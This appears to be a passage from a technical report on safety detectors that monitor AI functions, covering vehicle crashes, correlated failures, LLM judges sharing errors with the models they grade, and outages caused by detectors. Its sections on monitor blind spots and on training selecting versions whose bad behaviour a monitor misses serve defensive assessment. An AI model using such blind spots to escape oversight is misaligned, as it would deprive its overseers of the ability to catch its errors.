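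The guarantee doesn't cover the case where lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f1 be the probability that a lane fault makes the whole system fail, f2 the same for an obstacle fault that nothing catches, and f3 the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. When both faults are present, the probability of system failure is:

- f1 with Perception Simplex
- f1 + f2 × f3 − f1 × f2 × f3 with Synergistic Simplex
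- f1 + f2 − f1 × f2 with no safety layer

The paper calls the extra risk of the new design marginal, but its size depends on the values of f1, f2 and f3. If they are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the three probabilities are 20%, 56% and 92%. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, much like a car with faulty brakes, against which no Simplex design guarantees safety. That is reasonable if the two faults rarely coincide. However, their definition of independence covers only how data flow through the software, and low sun could make both outputs wrong at once.

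A test of the second link used the CARLA driving simulator and a network that drove as if a parked obstacle were not there. The safety layer braked for obstacles in the car's own lane, eased off the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes and ignored the rest. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the network alone crashed in all ten runs, while both Simplex designs avoided every crash by stopping. With the obstacle in the next lane, the car never crashed under any design, so every emergency stop was unnecessary. Perception Simplex completed one of ten routes, and Synergistic Simplex completed seven. The improvement came largely from replacing hard braking with a gentler response to the same obstacles.

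The researchers tested the replanning link separately, in another simulator, because the CARLA network could not accept constraints. The car completed 29 of 39 routes past an obstacle in its lane, succeeding when the planner happened to start a lane change before the car reached the braking zone. Nobody has yet tested the two links together. The experiments also assumed stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection, and real crashes have involved conditions outside these assumptions.

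### A one-second delay in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but then kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each change discarded the record of earlier positions, so the system never correctly predicted the pedestrian's path. It recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

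Uber had programmed the system to suppress braking for one second after it detected an emergency. During that second, the software was meant to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator in the driver's seat could take over. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. The concern was understandable, since Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode in the roughly 18 months before the crash, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB's count doesn't show how many of these followed needless braking.

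When the second was over, the software calculated that braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision. The system was designed not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h. The operator had been looking down at a phone and had received no alert when the delay began. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of the risks as a contributing factor.

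The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the system recognized the emergency. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by only 5 m/s² each second. If the car had braked immediately within these limits, it would still have struck the pedestrian at about 56 km/h. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. Braking that hard after a lag of 0.2 seconds would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 23 km/h. Removing the delay would therefore have achieved little unless Uber had also relaxed the braking limits.

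The car also had automatic emergency braking from Volvo, but this was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. The second reason is the handover problem from Simplex in a real car, which the companies solved by switching off one of the two systems.

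Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit the pedestrian at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance. In the 17 successful cases, braking delayed the car long enough for the pedestrian to walk out of its path. A response can avert a collision even when it starts too late to stop the car. This is a strong argument against Uber's rule of withholding hard braking once a crash seemed unavoidable. After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allowed in such cases, and it made Volvo's system available alongside its own.

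### A pull-over in San Francisco

Uber's system responded too weakly to an alarm, while a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco responded correctly at first and then did something worse. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked a quarter of a second before it hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h. Exponent concluded that the car may not have been able to avoid this collision and that a human driver probably couldn't have either.

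The car stopped less than two seconds after the impact. Less than a tenth of a second later, it drove forward about 6 metres with the pedestrian underneath, reaching 12 km/h.

The collision detector detected the impact, but the car's response depended on where the impact had occurred, and the software got that wrong. The pedestrian was lying low in front of the car, and the lidar sensors used to locate the impact picked up only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the impact as a side collision. After a side collision, the car was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane, whereas after a frontal collision with a person it would have made an emergency stop and stayed put. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the car's position as a valid stopping place.

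Pulling over is often right after a minor collision, because a stationary car in traffic is a hazard. But pulling over is very dangerous if somebody is under the car. If moving in that case would be 1,000 times as harmful as staying in the lane, then under the threshold rule the car may move only when the chance that a person is there is below about 0.1%. A car that has just hit something it can't identify will seldom have enough evidence to put the chance that low. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

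A much cruder check finally stopped the car. The pedestrian's body was resisting the car's movement, and one rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. The software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and stopped the car immediately. The check had no information about people, but stopping didn't require knowing where the pedestrian was.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury from this fault could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company's fleet had driven just over 5 million miles, so it could easily have operated for years without exposing the problem. Simulating the response to awkward collisions would have been a better way to look for it. Cruise recalled the software on 950 driving systems and said the update would have kept the car stationary.

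### Requests for confirmation during a power cut

A response that is harmless when one car makes it can be harmful when many cars make it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

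Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains part of what happened. The company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before going ahead, a step Waymo had introduced as a precaution. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of failed lights.

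An invented example shows how quickly a backlog can build up. Suppose 20 people answer requests and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 2,400 an hour. On a normal day with 240 requests an hour, a car hardly waits. If a power cut raises the number to 3,000 an hour, 600 requests will be waiting after one hour, and a new one will take 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue. After two hours, the wait will be half an hour.

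The term a × c2 assumes that each false alarm does the same harm however many others there are. This fails when alarms draw on the same limited resource, such as staff or road space. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so staff might have to free particular cars before others could move. An assessor should therefore estimate c2 for the worst plausible hour as well as the average one. The designer also has to decide where a car waits for an answer and what it does in the meantime.

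According to Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park during the power cut so it could return the cars to their depots in waves. Waymo then began updating its software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. Its cars were involved in traffic jams again during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the city's mayor afterwards asked California for statewide standards on how autonomous vehicles should operate during major events and emergencies.

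## Checking whether the detector fails together with the AI

If the detector misses a dangerous error by the AI function, the system's response to detected errors can't help. A detector that did well in its own tests may still miss such errors often, because situations that cause the AI function to fail can also cause the detector to fail. An assessor therefore needs to know how often the two fail together, and can't calculate this from their separate failure rates.

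### Why the two failure rates can't be multiplied

Suppose the warehouse robot's camera network misses a person in 1% of encounters, and the laser scanner also misses the person in 1%. If the failures were independent, both would miss the person in 1% of 1% of encounters, or one in 10,000. But if both miss the person in 0.5% of encounters when tested together, they fail together in one encounter in 200, which is 50 times as often.

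The correct formula is

P(both fail) = pA × pB + covariance,

where pA and pB are the two failure rates and the covariance measures how much more often the failures coincide than they would by chance. In the example, 0.005 = 0.0001 + 0.0049, so nearly all the joint risk comes from the covariance. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the covariance in terms of the correlation ρ between the two kinds of failure:

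covariance = ρ × √(pA(1 − pA)) × √(pB(1 − pB))

Here ρ is about 0.5. The two failure rates alone would allow any joint rate from zero to 1%.

In 10,000 encounters, the network overlooks 100 people, and the scanner overlooks 50 of the same people. The scanner therefore covers at most 50% of the network's errors, and less if some of its alarms come too late. If the scanner still failed in 1% of encounters but independently of the network, it would catch about 99% of those errors.

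Failures can coincide this often even if the two components don't influence each other. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe an explanation that Eckhardt and Lee proposed in 1985: some demands are harder than others, so a failure of one component is evidence that the demand was hard. Suppose that 98% of the robot's encounters are easy and neither component ever fails in them. In the other 2%, low sun shines straight at the robot, and each component independently fails half the time. Each then fails in 1% of all encounters, and both fail in a quarter of the hard ones, or 0.5% of the total, which matches the figures above.

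Experiments in the 1980s and 1990s supported this explanation. Independently developed versions of the same program tended to fail together more often than expected by chance, although using several versions still helped on average. Littlewood and Miller later showed that the covariance can also be negative if different demands are difficult for different components. If only the camera failed in low sun and only the scanner failed in dust, and the two conditions never occurred together, the robot would never lose both sensors at once. Littlewood and Povyakalo doubt that an assessor could ever be certain that a particular pair achieves this.

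### Why people multiply them anyway

Assuming that two systems fail independently is tempting because it greatly reduces the testing needed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), an industry paper, aims for at most one accident from a sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. Showing this directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. If a car had two independent sensing systems, each would have to meet a far less demanding target. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes this calculation for a camera system and a radar and lidar system. It uses a human-level crash probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ as the failure rate of each, and squaring that gives a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ that both fail.

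The 2017 paper gives a reason for expecting approximate independence. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the camera may miss an object while the lidar detects a "ghost" in the particles. An overcautious lidar would still back up the camera, but dense fog also cuts lidar's range sharply, so both sensors can miss the same pedestrian. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) examines the same way of reducing the test data needed and warns that it works only if the subsystems are independent, which they may not be.

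Engineers sometimes try to allow for dependence by using pessimistic failure rates. Littlewood and Povyakalo discussed one case with engineers involved in licensing a protection system with two software channels, either of which could act alone. The system was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a million. The engineers put the channels' failure probabilities at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², which they believed were much too high, and multiplied them to get 10⁻⁶. They expected this pessimism to make up for any dependence between the channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that nobody had checked whether the pessimism was large enough.

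They suggest that the assessor state a doubt, d, which is the probability that the channels fail together more often than independence would imply. In the worst case, the better channel gives no protection beyond its own failure rate, so

P(system fails) ≤ (1 − d) × pA × pB + d × (the smaller of pA and pB).

For the robot, a doubt of 10% gives a limit of about 0.11%, which is eleven times the product. The second term makes up most of the limit even when the doubt is small.

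Testing the complete system can reduce doubt about whether the channels fail independently. Suppose their failure probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. If they failed independently, the system's failure probability would be 10⁻⁷. To support a claim of 10⁻⁶, an assessor with a 10% doubt needs 43,667 demands without a system failure, while one with a 1% doubt needs 1,055. Without any knowledge of the channels, supporting the same claim at 95% confidence would take about three million failure-free demands. A doubt as low as 1% is hard to justify, especially for two learned components whose weaknesses nobody can list.

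### What the AI function and the detector can share

A common cause is a single fault or condition that makes both components fail. A fault in a shared sensor is the most obvious example, and Littlewood and Rushby's equation counts such failures separately, in M1 and M2. Software that processes the sensor's signal can also be a common cause. Littlewood and Rushby mention that a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in the readings of an Airbus A330's angle to the airflow led to an accident near Learmonth, Australia, on 7 October 2008. If several otherwise different programs use the same processed readings, an error like this can give all of them wrong data.

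Separate sensors can be exposed to the same weather, heat and vibration. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts camera, lidar and radar faults by whether they come from hardware, the environment, calibration, software, or several causes acting together. It cites studies in which temperature changes made the calibration of both lidar and radar drift. A hot day could therefore shift the readings of two sensors that work on different physical principles, and comparing those readings might not reveal the error if both shifted the same way.

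The same cause can produce a failure and weaken the response to it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a slippery road, which impairs a car's steering and also prevents its fail-safe braking from slowing it quickly enough. According to the framework, engineers can often prevent hardware and software faults from spreading between components. However, when the problem is a limit in what sensors and algorithms can do, using sensors that work on different principles reduces the shared influences but can't remove them entirely.

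Learned detectors can share the AI's weaknesses in more ways. If the people who labelled the training images overlooked workers in dark clothing, a network and a detector trained on those labels may both learn to overlook them. Detectors that read the AI function's internal values are particularly vulnerable to failing with it, because a corrupted image also corrupts the values they examine. This may be one reason such a detector caught so few errors under heavy noise in the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues.

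Assumptions shared by the detector and the AI are harder to trace than shared cables. The designers of both may have assumed that nobody would lie on the floor, or both programs may use the same map. A data-flow diagram won't show these assumptions, so hazard reviewers have to ask which assumptions each component depends on.

### A safer driver in a less safe car

Even a correct coverage figure applies only to the version of the AI function that was tested. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether it works to measure coverage once and then, after every update, multiply the share of errors the detector misses by the new version's accident rate.

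The controller was a neural network trained by trial and error to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved at five stages of training. It handled everything from perception to the control of the car. The detector was a conventional program that used lidar, a sensor the controller didn't have. It compared two successive scans to track objects, estimate how fast the car was approaching them, and calculate whether the car needed to brake.

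The researchers started test trips at 150 places in the simulated city and ran each trip with four levels of traffic and four random seeds, for 2,400 scenarios. The default traffic was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Each version of the controller drove every scenario without the detector until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the recorded driving with the detector running, but let the detector brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This ensured that the detector faced the same hazard, since an earlier false alarm might otherwise have slowed the car and kept it from meeting that hazard.

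The table compares the second and fifth stages. Crashes are per 100 km.

| Traffic | Crashes, controller alone | Coverage | Crashes with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 50 → 29 | 76% → 57% | 12.0 → 12.5 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 48 → 32 | 73% → 54% | 13.0 → 14.7 |
| Twice the vehicles | 69 → 51 | 75% → 60% | 17.3 → 20.4 |
| Twice both | 74 → 55 | 74% → 60% | 19.2 → 22.0 |

The controller became safer at every traffic level, but the car with its detector became less safe. With twice as many vehicles, the controller alone crashed 26% less often, while the car with its detector crashed 18% more often.

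Results from the default traffic show how this can happen. At stage 2, the detector prevented 38 of the 50 crashes per 100 km and left 12. At stage 5, it prevented between 16 and 17 of the 29 and left slightly more than 12. On balance, training had removed crashes that the detector would have prevented anyway. With twice the vehicles, the number of crashes the detector could not prevent rose, so the later controller got into more situations that were hard for the detector.

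If an engineer had used the coverage measured at stage 2 to calculate the crash rate at stage 5, the estimate would have been 10.7 crashes per 100 km, averaged over the four traffic levels. That would have been a large improvement on the 15.4 at stage 2, but the rate actually rose to 17.4, so the estimate would have been 39% too low.

An update therefore changes both f and k in the condition f × k × c1 > a × c2 + s. In the default traffic, f fell by 42%, but f × k, the number of crashes the detector prevented, fell by 57%. Coverage sometimes moved in the same direction as the controller's performance, though. Both got worse between stages 2 and 3, and in the default traffic both improved between stages 3 and 4. Coverage seems to depend on which kinds of dangerous situation the controller creates, which its overall accident rate doesn't show.

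### How far the CARLA result can be trusted

The simulated car was very immature. Even its best version, on its own, crashed about once every 3.4 km in the default traffic. Terrosi and colleagues chose such a car because it crashed often enough to produce a countable number of crashes, and they say their result shows only that the effect can occur, not how often it does. A well-trained controller's errors might change less from one version to the next. They might also be rarer and more unusual, which would make them harder for a simple detector to catch.

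The detector could not cause a crash in this experiment. It could brake only when a crash was already coming, and the simulation ignored the risk that needless braking would get the car hit from behind. Yet the detector raised false alarms on 0.4% to 1% of harmless frames, or roughly 140 to 360 frames an hour at ten frames a second. The study therefore can't show whether the detector would have been worth having on a real road. It also counted a bump against a fence the same as hitting a group of pedestrians.

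The paper gives no margins of error. Each traffic level had 600 trips with at most one crash each, and by a rough calculation, chance alone could produce an 18% gap at one level about one time in ten. The change went in the same direction at all four levels, which is more convincing than the gap at any one level. The fall in coverage is much too large to be due to sampling chance, but it comes from one training run and one detector.

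Nobody appears to have published a replication or a follow-up. Terrosi and colleagues proposed repeating the training many times to see how common the effect is, and using better-trained controllers. They also asked whether coverage would fall further if engineers used the detector's alarms to train the controller. It plausibly would, because the controller would learn to avoid the situations that the detector recognises.

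### Language models that make the same mistakes

There is much more evidence on shared errors in language models, because researchers can test hundreds of models on thousands of questions. Developers often use one language model to detect another's errors. The detecting model, often called a judge, misses an error when it accepts a wrong answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. For 349 models on another leaderboard, with more options per question, it was 42%, compared with about 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. So did more accurate models, even when their companies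 and architectures differed.

Kim and colleagues also had models act as judges, marking an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because a shared mistake counted as a correct answer.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine AI judges that marked other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The researchers measured each judge's similarity to each model by how much more their mistakes overlapped than would be expected by chance, given their accuracy. The average correlation between this similarity and the judge's marks was 0.84. Some of that reflects real quality, since better models tend to resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained.

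One of the judges, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). Goel and colleagues caution that they have not shown that similarity between the judge and the model causes the higher marks. They also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

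Studies from 2026 examined whether adding more judges solves the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

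With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much information as about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous answers were right 91% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the correct answer was defined as the one most of 100 people chose, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

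A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

If a system has more than one detector, an assessor has to count directly how often three or more components fail at once. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of components cannot determine this rate. Chen also gave 67 models the same mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. The size of this gap is uncertain because the observed figure rests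 on only 17 problems.

Choosing a judge from another company may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models in pairs on true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal values. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Overall, both classifiers in a pair accepted the same false statement in 9.1% of cases, compared with 13.3% for the models' written answers. This improvement came only from the classifiers' greater accuracy, because their errors were at least as strongly correlated as those in the written answers.

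The formula with the correlation term shows why greater accuracy can reduce both joint errors and coverage. If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they are both wrong on 8.8% of questions, so the second model catches 56% of the first one's errors. If each model's error rate falls to 10% and the correlation rises to 0.5, they are both wrong on only 5.5% of questions, but the second model catches 45% of the first one's errors. The total risk still falls in this example, unlike in the CARLA study, but anyone who assumed that coverage was still 56% would expect joint errors on only 4.4% of questions.

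These tests used fixed questions and statements. A judge that reads another model's work step by step may still catch errors it would have made itself. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make AI models monitorable are weakening in newer models.

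### Testing for dependence

The simplest test is to run both components on the same cases and compare how often the detector fails when the AI function is right with how often it fails when the AI function is wrong. If the failures were independent, the two rates would be equal. In the robot example, the scanner misses about 0.5% of the people the network finds and 50% of the people the network misses. This test works only for detectors that do the same job as the AI function, such as finding people. For other detectors, the assessor has to compare the measured coverage with the coverage random alarms would achieve.

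The precision of the result depends on the number of AI function failures observed, and these are scarce. At a 1% failure rate, it takes about 5,000 encounters to collect 50 failures. If the detector misses 25 of them, the true share of failures it misses could still be anywhere from about 36% to 64%.

Testers can produce more failures by **injecting faults** into recorded sensor data. Possenti and colleagues have released a free toolkit with 94 routines for this: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Each fault has four levels of severity and can occur in bursts, and the toolkit labels every affected frame. Testers can use it to find which faults make both the AI function and the detector fail.

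The choice of faults can easily hide failures that the detector shares with the AI. If the tester disturbs the camera but leaves the lidar data clean, the lidar will look like an excellent backup. Rain, spray and dirt reach all the sensors on a vehicle, so the tester should disturb all the sensors together, with severities that match the same weather. Altered recordings can't show how the car would have behaved, so the tester should also repeat the worst combinations of faults in a simulator or on a test track.

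**Separate sensors** need to be tested for independence. Engineers can disconnect or cover each sensor in turn, and disconnect each power supply, clock and processing unit, to check that no single loss disables both the AI and the detector. In the software, they can trace which learned outputs the detector uses and check that these are independent of the function it guards, as the proof by Bansal and colleagues requires. Engineers should also check that someone notices when a sensor is lost. Possenti and colleagues point out that methods for combining sensors can mask a degraded one without identifying it, so a vehicle may drive for weeks with only one working sensor.

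For language models, Gorbett and colleagues offer a test that needs no answer key. The tester takes two statements of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72, and asks each model about each statement separately. If both models accept both statements, both have accepted the false one. The rate of such cases is a lower limit on how often the models accept the same false statement, and it can be far below the actual rate. The test misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because neither model's answers contradict each other.

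In the CARLA study, Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the AI function and its detector together whenever the learned component changes, and they acknowledge that this is much more work than testing each separately. Old recordings of dangerous errors are useful for checking that the detector still works, but they show the mistakes of an earlier version, so testers must also run the new version on new trips. They should report its accident rate alone, its accident rate with the detector, and the coverage, because the first figure can improve while the second gets worse. They should repeat the test whenever the detector, the sensors or the operating conditions change.

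Developers can also create dependence through how they choose between versions of the AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for keeping very capable AI systems safe, recommends that monitoring be as unrelated as possible to the methods used in training, since the monitor is there to catch what training failed to remove. If developers keep picking the version that sets off the fewest alarms, they may select one whose bad behaviour the monitor can't detect. According to the plan, this effect should be minor in practice. A team can check for it by reserving a second detector, or a set of labelled failures, that plays no part in choosing versions. If alarms from the first detector fall while the reserved check finds as many errors as before, the first detector is catching a smaller share of the errors.

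The coverage of a new version is unknown until its joint tests are complete. Until then, the cautious estimate of its accident rate is the rate for the AI function alone plus the rate of any accidents the detector causes.

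## Crashes, delays and attacks that the detector adds

A detector can cause an accident without misjudging anything. It shares a computer, a power supply or a data link with the AI function, and it can usually stop the machine. It can crash and make other software crash too, use time or computing power that the AI function needs, pass bad data to other components, or give an attacker a way to interfere. Most of this harm belongs in the term s of the condition f × k × c1 > a × c2 + s.

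The two cases below come from tools that protect computer networks. They show how a detector's fault can spread through a system, but not how often this happens in vehicles or hospitals.

### A bot detector that blocked web traffic

Cloudflare carries internet traffic for other companies' websites. Its Bot Management tool uses a machine-learning model to score each request by whether it seems to come from a person or a bot, and site owners can block requests based on the score. The model needs a file that lists the traits of a request it uses, called features. Because bots change quickly, Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

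According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025 made the query behind this file return duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for 200. The new file contained more than 200, and the code crashed because it had no other way to handle the error. The bot detector was one step in the software that handles traffic, so from 11:28 visitors to many websites saw error pages.

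At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so each run could produce a good file or a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. They eventually restored an earlier file, and most traffic was flowing by 14:30. During the outage, a tool that screens out bots at login also failed, and many customers could not log in to change their settings. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing further outages, reports that the company's security systems also kept staff from tools they needed for the repair.

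This outage would have happened even if the bot detector had caught every bot and raised no false alarms.

### A detector inside the operating system

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), this part runs there so that it can observe activity across the system and start early enough to catch malware that launches before ordinary programs.

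In February 2024, CrowdStrike updated its security software to detect attacks that abuse a channel programs use to exchange data. The definition for the new detections listed 21 input values, but the code supplied only 20. The tests and the first four detection files accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never tried to read it. On 19 July, a new file required a particular value there. The software read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. A separate program had checked the file before release, but it missed the error because it was also written for 21 inputs.

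CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The fault was in a set of pattern-matching rules, which CrowdStrike keeps separate from Falcon's machine-learning models.

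Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the CrowdStrike outage's effect on American hospitals by scanning their internet-facing services. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 services disrupted, 239 had a direct role in patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical images. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days. Repairs were slow because staff needed direct access to each computer. The researchers did not measure harm to patients, and their scans could not show whether staff had found workarounds.

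To test for crashes, engineers should stop the detector's program while the machine is working, disconnect the detector's power, fill its memory, and give it empty, oversized and corrupted files. They then check that the AI function keeps running or that the machine reaches its intended safe state. The test has to use the real detector. CrowdStrike's checking program was built on the same mistaken assumption about the inputs, so it missed the fault. Loading the file on a single Windows machine would probably have exposed it.

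### Late answers

A driving or robot system has to act within a fixed time, so a correct answer that arrives late can be as dangerous as a wrong one. *Demo Abstract* (2022) describes a small robot that ran a lane follower, an object detector and an error detector on one processor. The lane follower met its deadlines, but the object detector slowed drastically. The researchers attribute this to the three programs filling the robot's 2 GB of memory, which forced the computer to keep moving data in and out of it. The error detector took up to 800 milliseconds to respond, enough time for a warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres a second to travel 1.2 metres.

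Suppose that sharing a processor adds d dangerous errors an hour because the AI function's answers are late. The detector then leaves (f + d) × (1 − k) dangerous errors an hour, compared with f if nobody had installed it. It reduces them only if

k > d ÷ (f + d).

If d is three times f, the detector must catch more than 75% of all errors to achieve anything, even before the assessor counts false alarms. Coverage may also be lower for late answers than for the others, because a shortage of computing power that delays an answer can also delay the detector. In the experiment in *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* (2021), the detector lacked the resources to process every camera image.

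*Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) includes missed deadlines in a risk calculation for a camera-based braking system. Yuhas and Easwaran chose the settings of the object detector and the error detector together, including the size and speed of each network, and limited the pair's average processor time to what the original object detector had used. The calculated risk was 42.3% lower than without an error detector. However, the calculation assumes that the two networks' errors are independent when both finish on time, which is often untrue.

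Some detectors are fast. The one in *EvoEye* takes 6.26 milliseconds per check on an ordinary processor. Detectors that use language models are usually much slower. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested several that compare a driving model's written reasoning with the path it plans. The driving model produces ten plans a second, and most of the detectors could not keep up. A detector using one faster model made more than ten checks a second in one set-up and nearly ten in another. These rates are based on the median delay, so a designer would still need to find out how long the slowest checks take.

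Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, describe a timing test that suits a detector and an AI function sharing one graphics processor. They found the highest rate at which a network running alone always finished on time. They then held it at that rate while raising a second network's load from one image a second to its maximum, and counted the first network's late answers. On one small board, the two networks together drew about 20 watts, the most the board could supply, and the processor's speed dropped to about half. A test that leaves out some of the finished product's programs could miss this kind of slowdown.

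For a machine that moves, the assessor also needs the total time from taking the image to stopping the motors. The 2021 robot experiment had separate timings for image capture, the detector's calculation and the motor's reaction, which show where any delay arises. Tests should include the heaviest plausible load. Waymo had found that its confirmation requests worked well in smaller power cuts, but the December 2025 power cut produced a backlog.

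### Bad data in other components

Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its traffic software when the oversized file arrived. The new version crashed, while the old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have blocked many real visitors too. The old version's failure produced no error pages, and plausible wrong values like these can go unnoticed for longer than a crash.

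A robot or car faces the same risk if other software uses the detector's output for more than raising an alarm. In Synergistic Simplex, for example, the safety layer can send obstacle positions to the AI function. If a position is wrong, the AI function's new plan may lead into the real obstacle, and the safety layer may approve the plan because it checks it against the same wrong position.

A frozen detector is also dangerous. If its last message was "no alarm", the rest of the system may keep using that message indefinitely. Designers can add a counter that goes up with every message, so the receiving software can tell when the messages have stopped changing. Testers should replace the detector's output with missing, frozen, outdated and impossible values and check that the receiving software rejects each one. A wrong value within the normal range will pass these checks, so catching it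 requires a second source of information.

### Deliberate triggering

An attacker who can cause false alarms can stop the system. The false-alarm rate from ordinary tests does not measure this risk, because an attacker can choose the time and place and may be able to stop many machines at once. The assessor should therefore base c2 on the worst moment for a stop and ask security specialists how difficult an attack would be.

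An attacker might instead disable the detector, so that the AI function's errors go uncaught, or tamper with the detector's updates. After the July 2024 crash, CrowdStrike and outside researchers examined whether attackers could exploit the flaw that caused it. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concludes that attackers could not use the flaw to run their own code remotely or to gain extra privileges on a computer.

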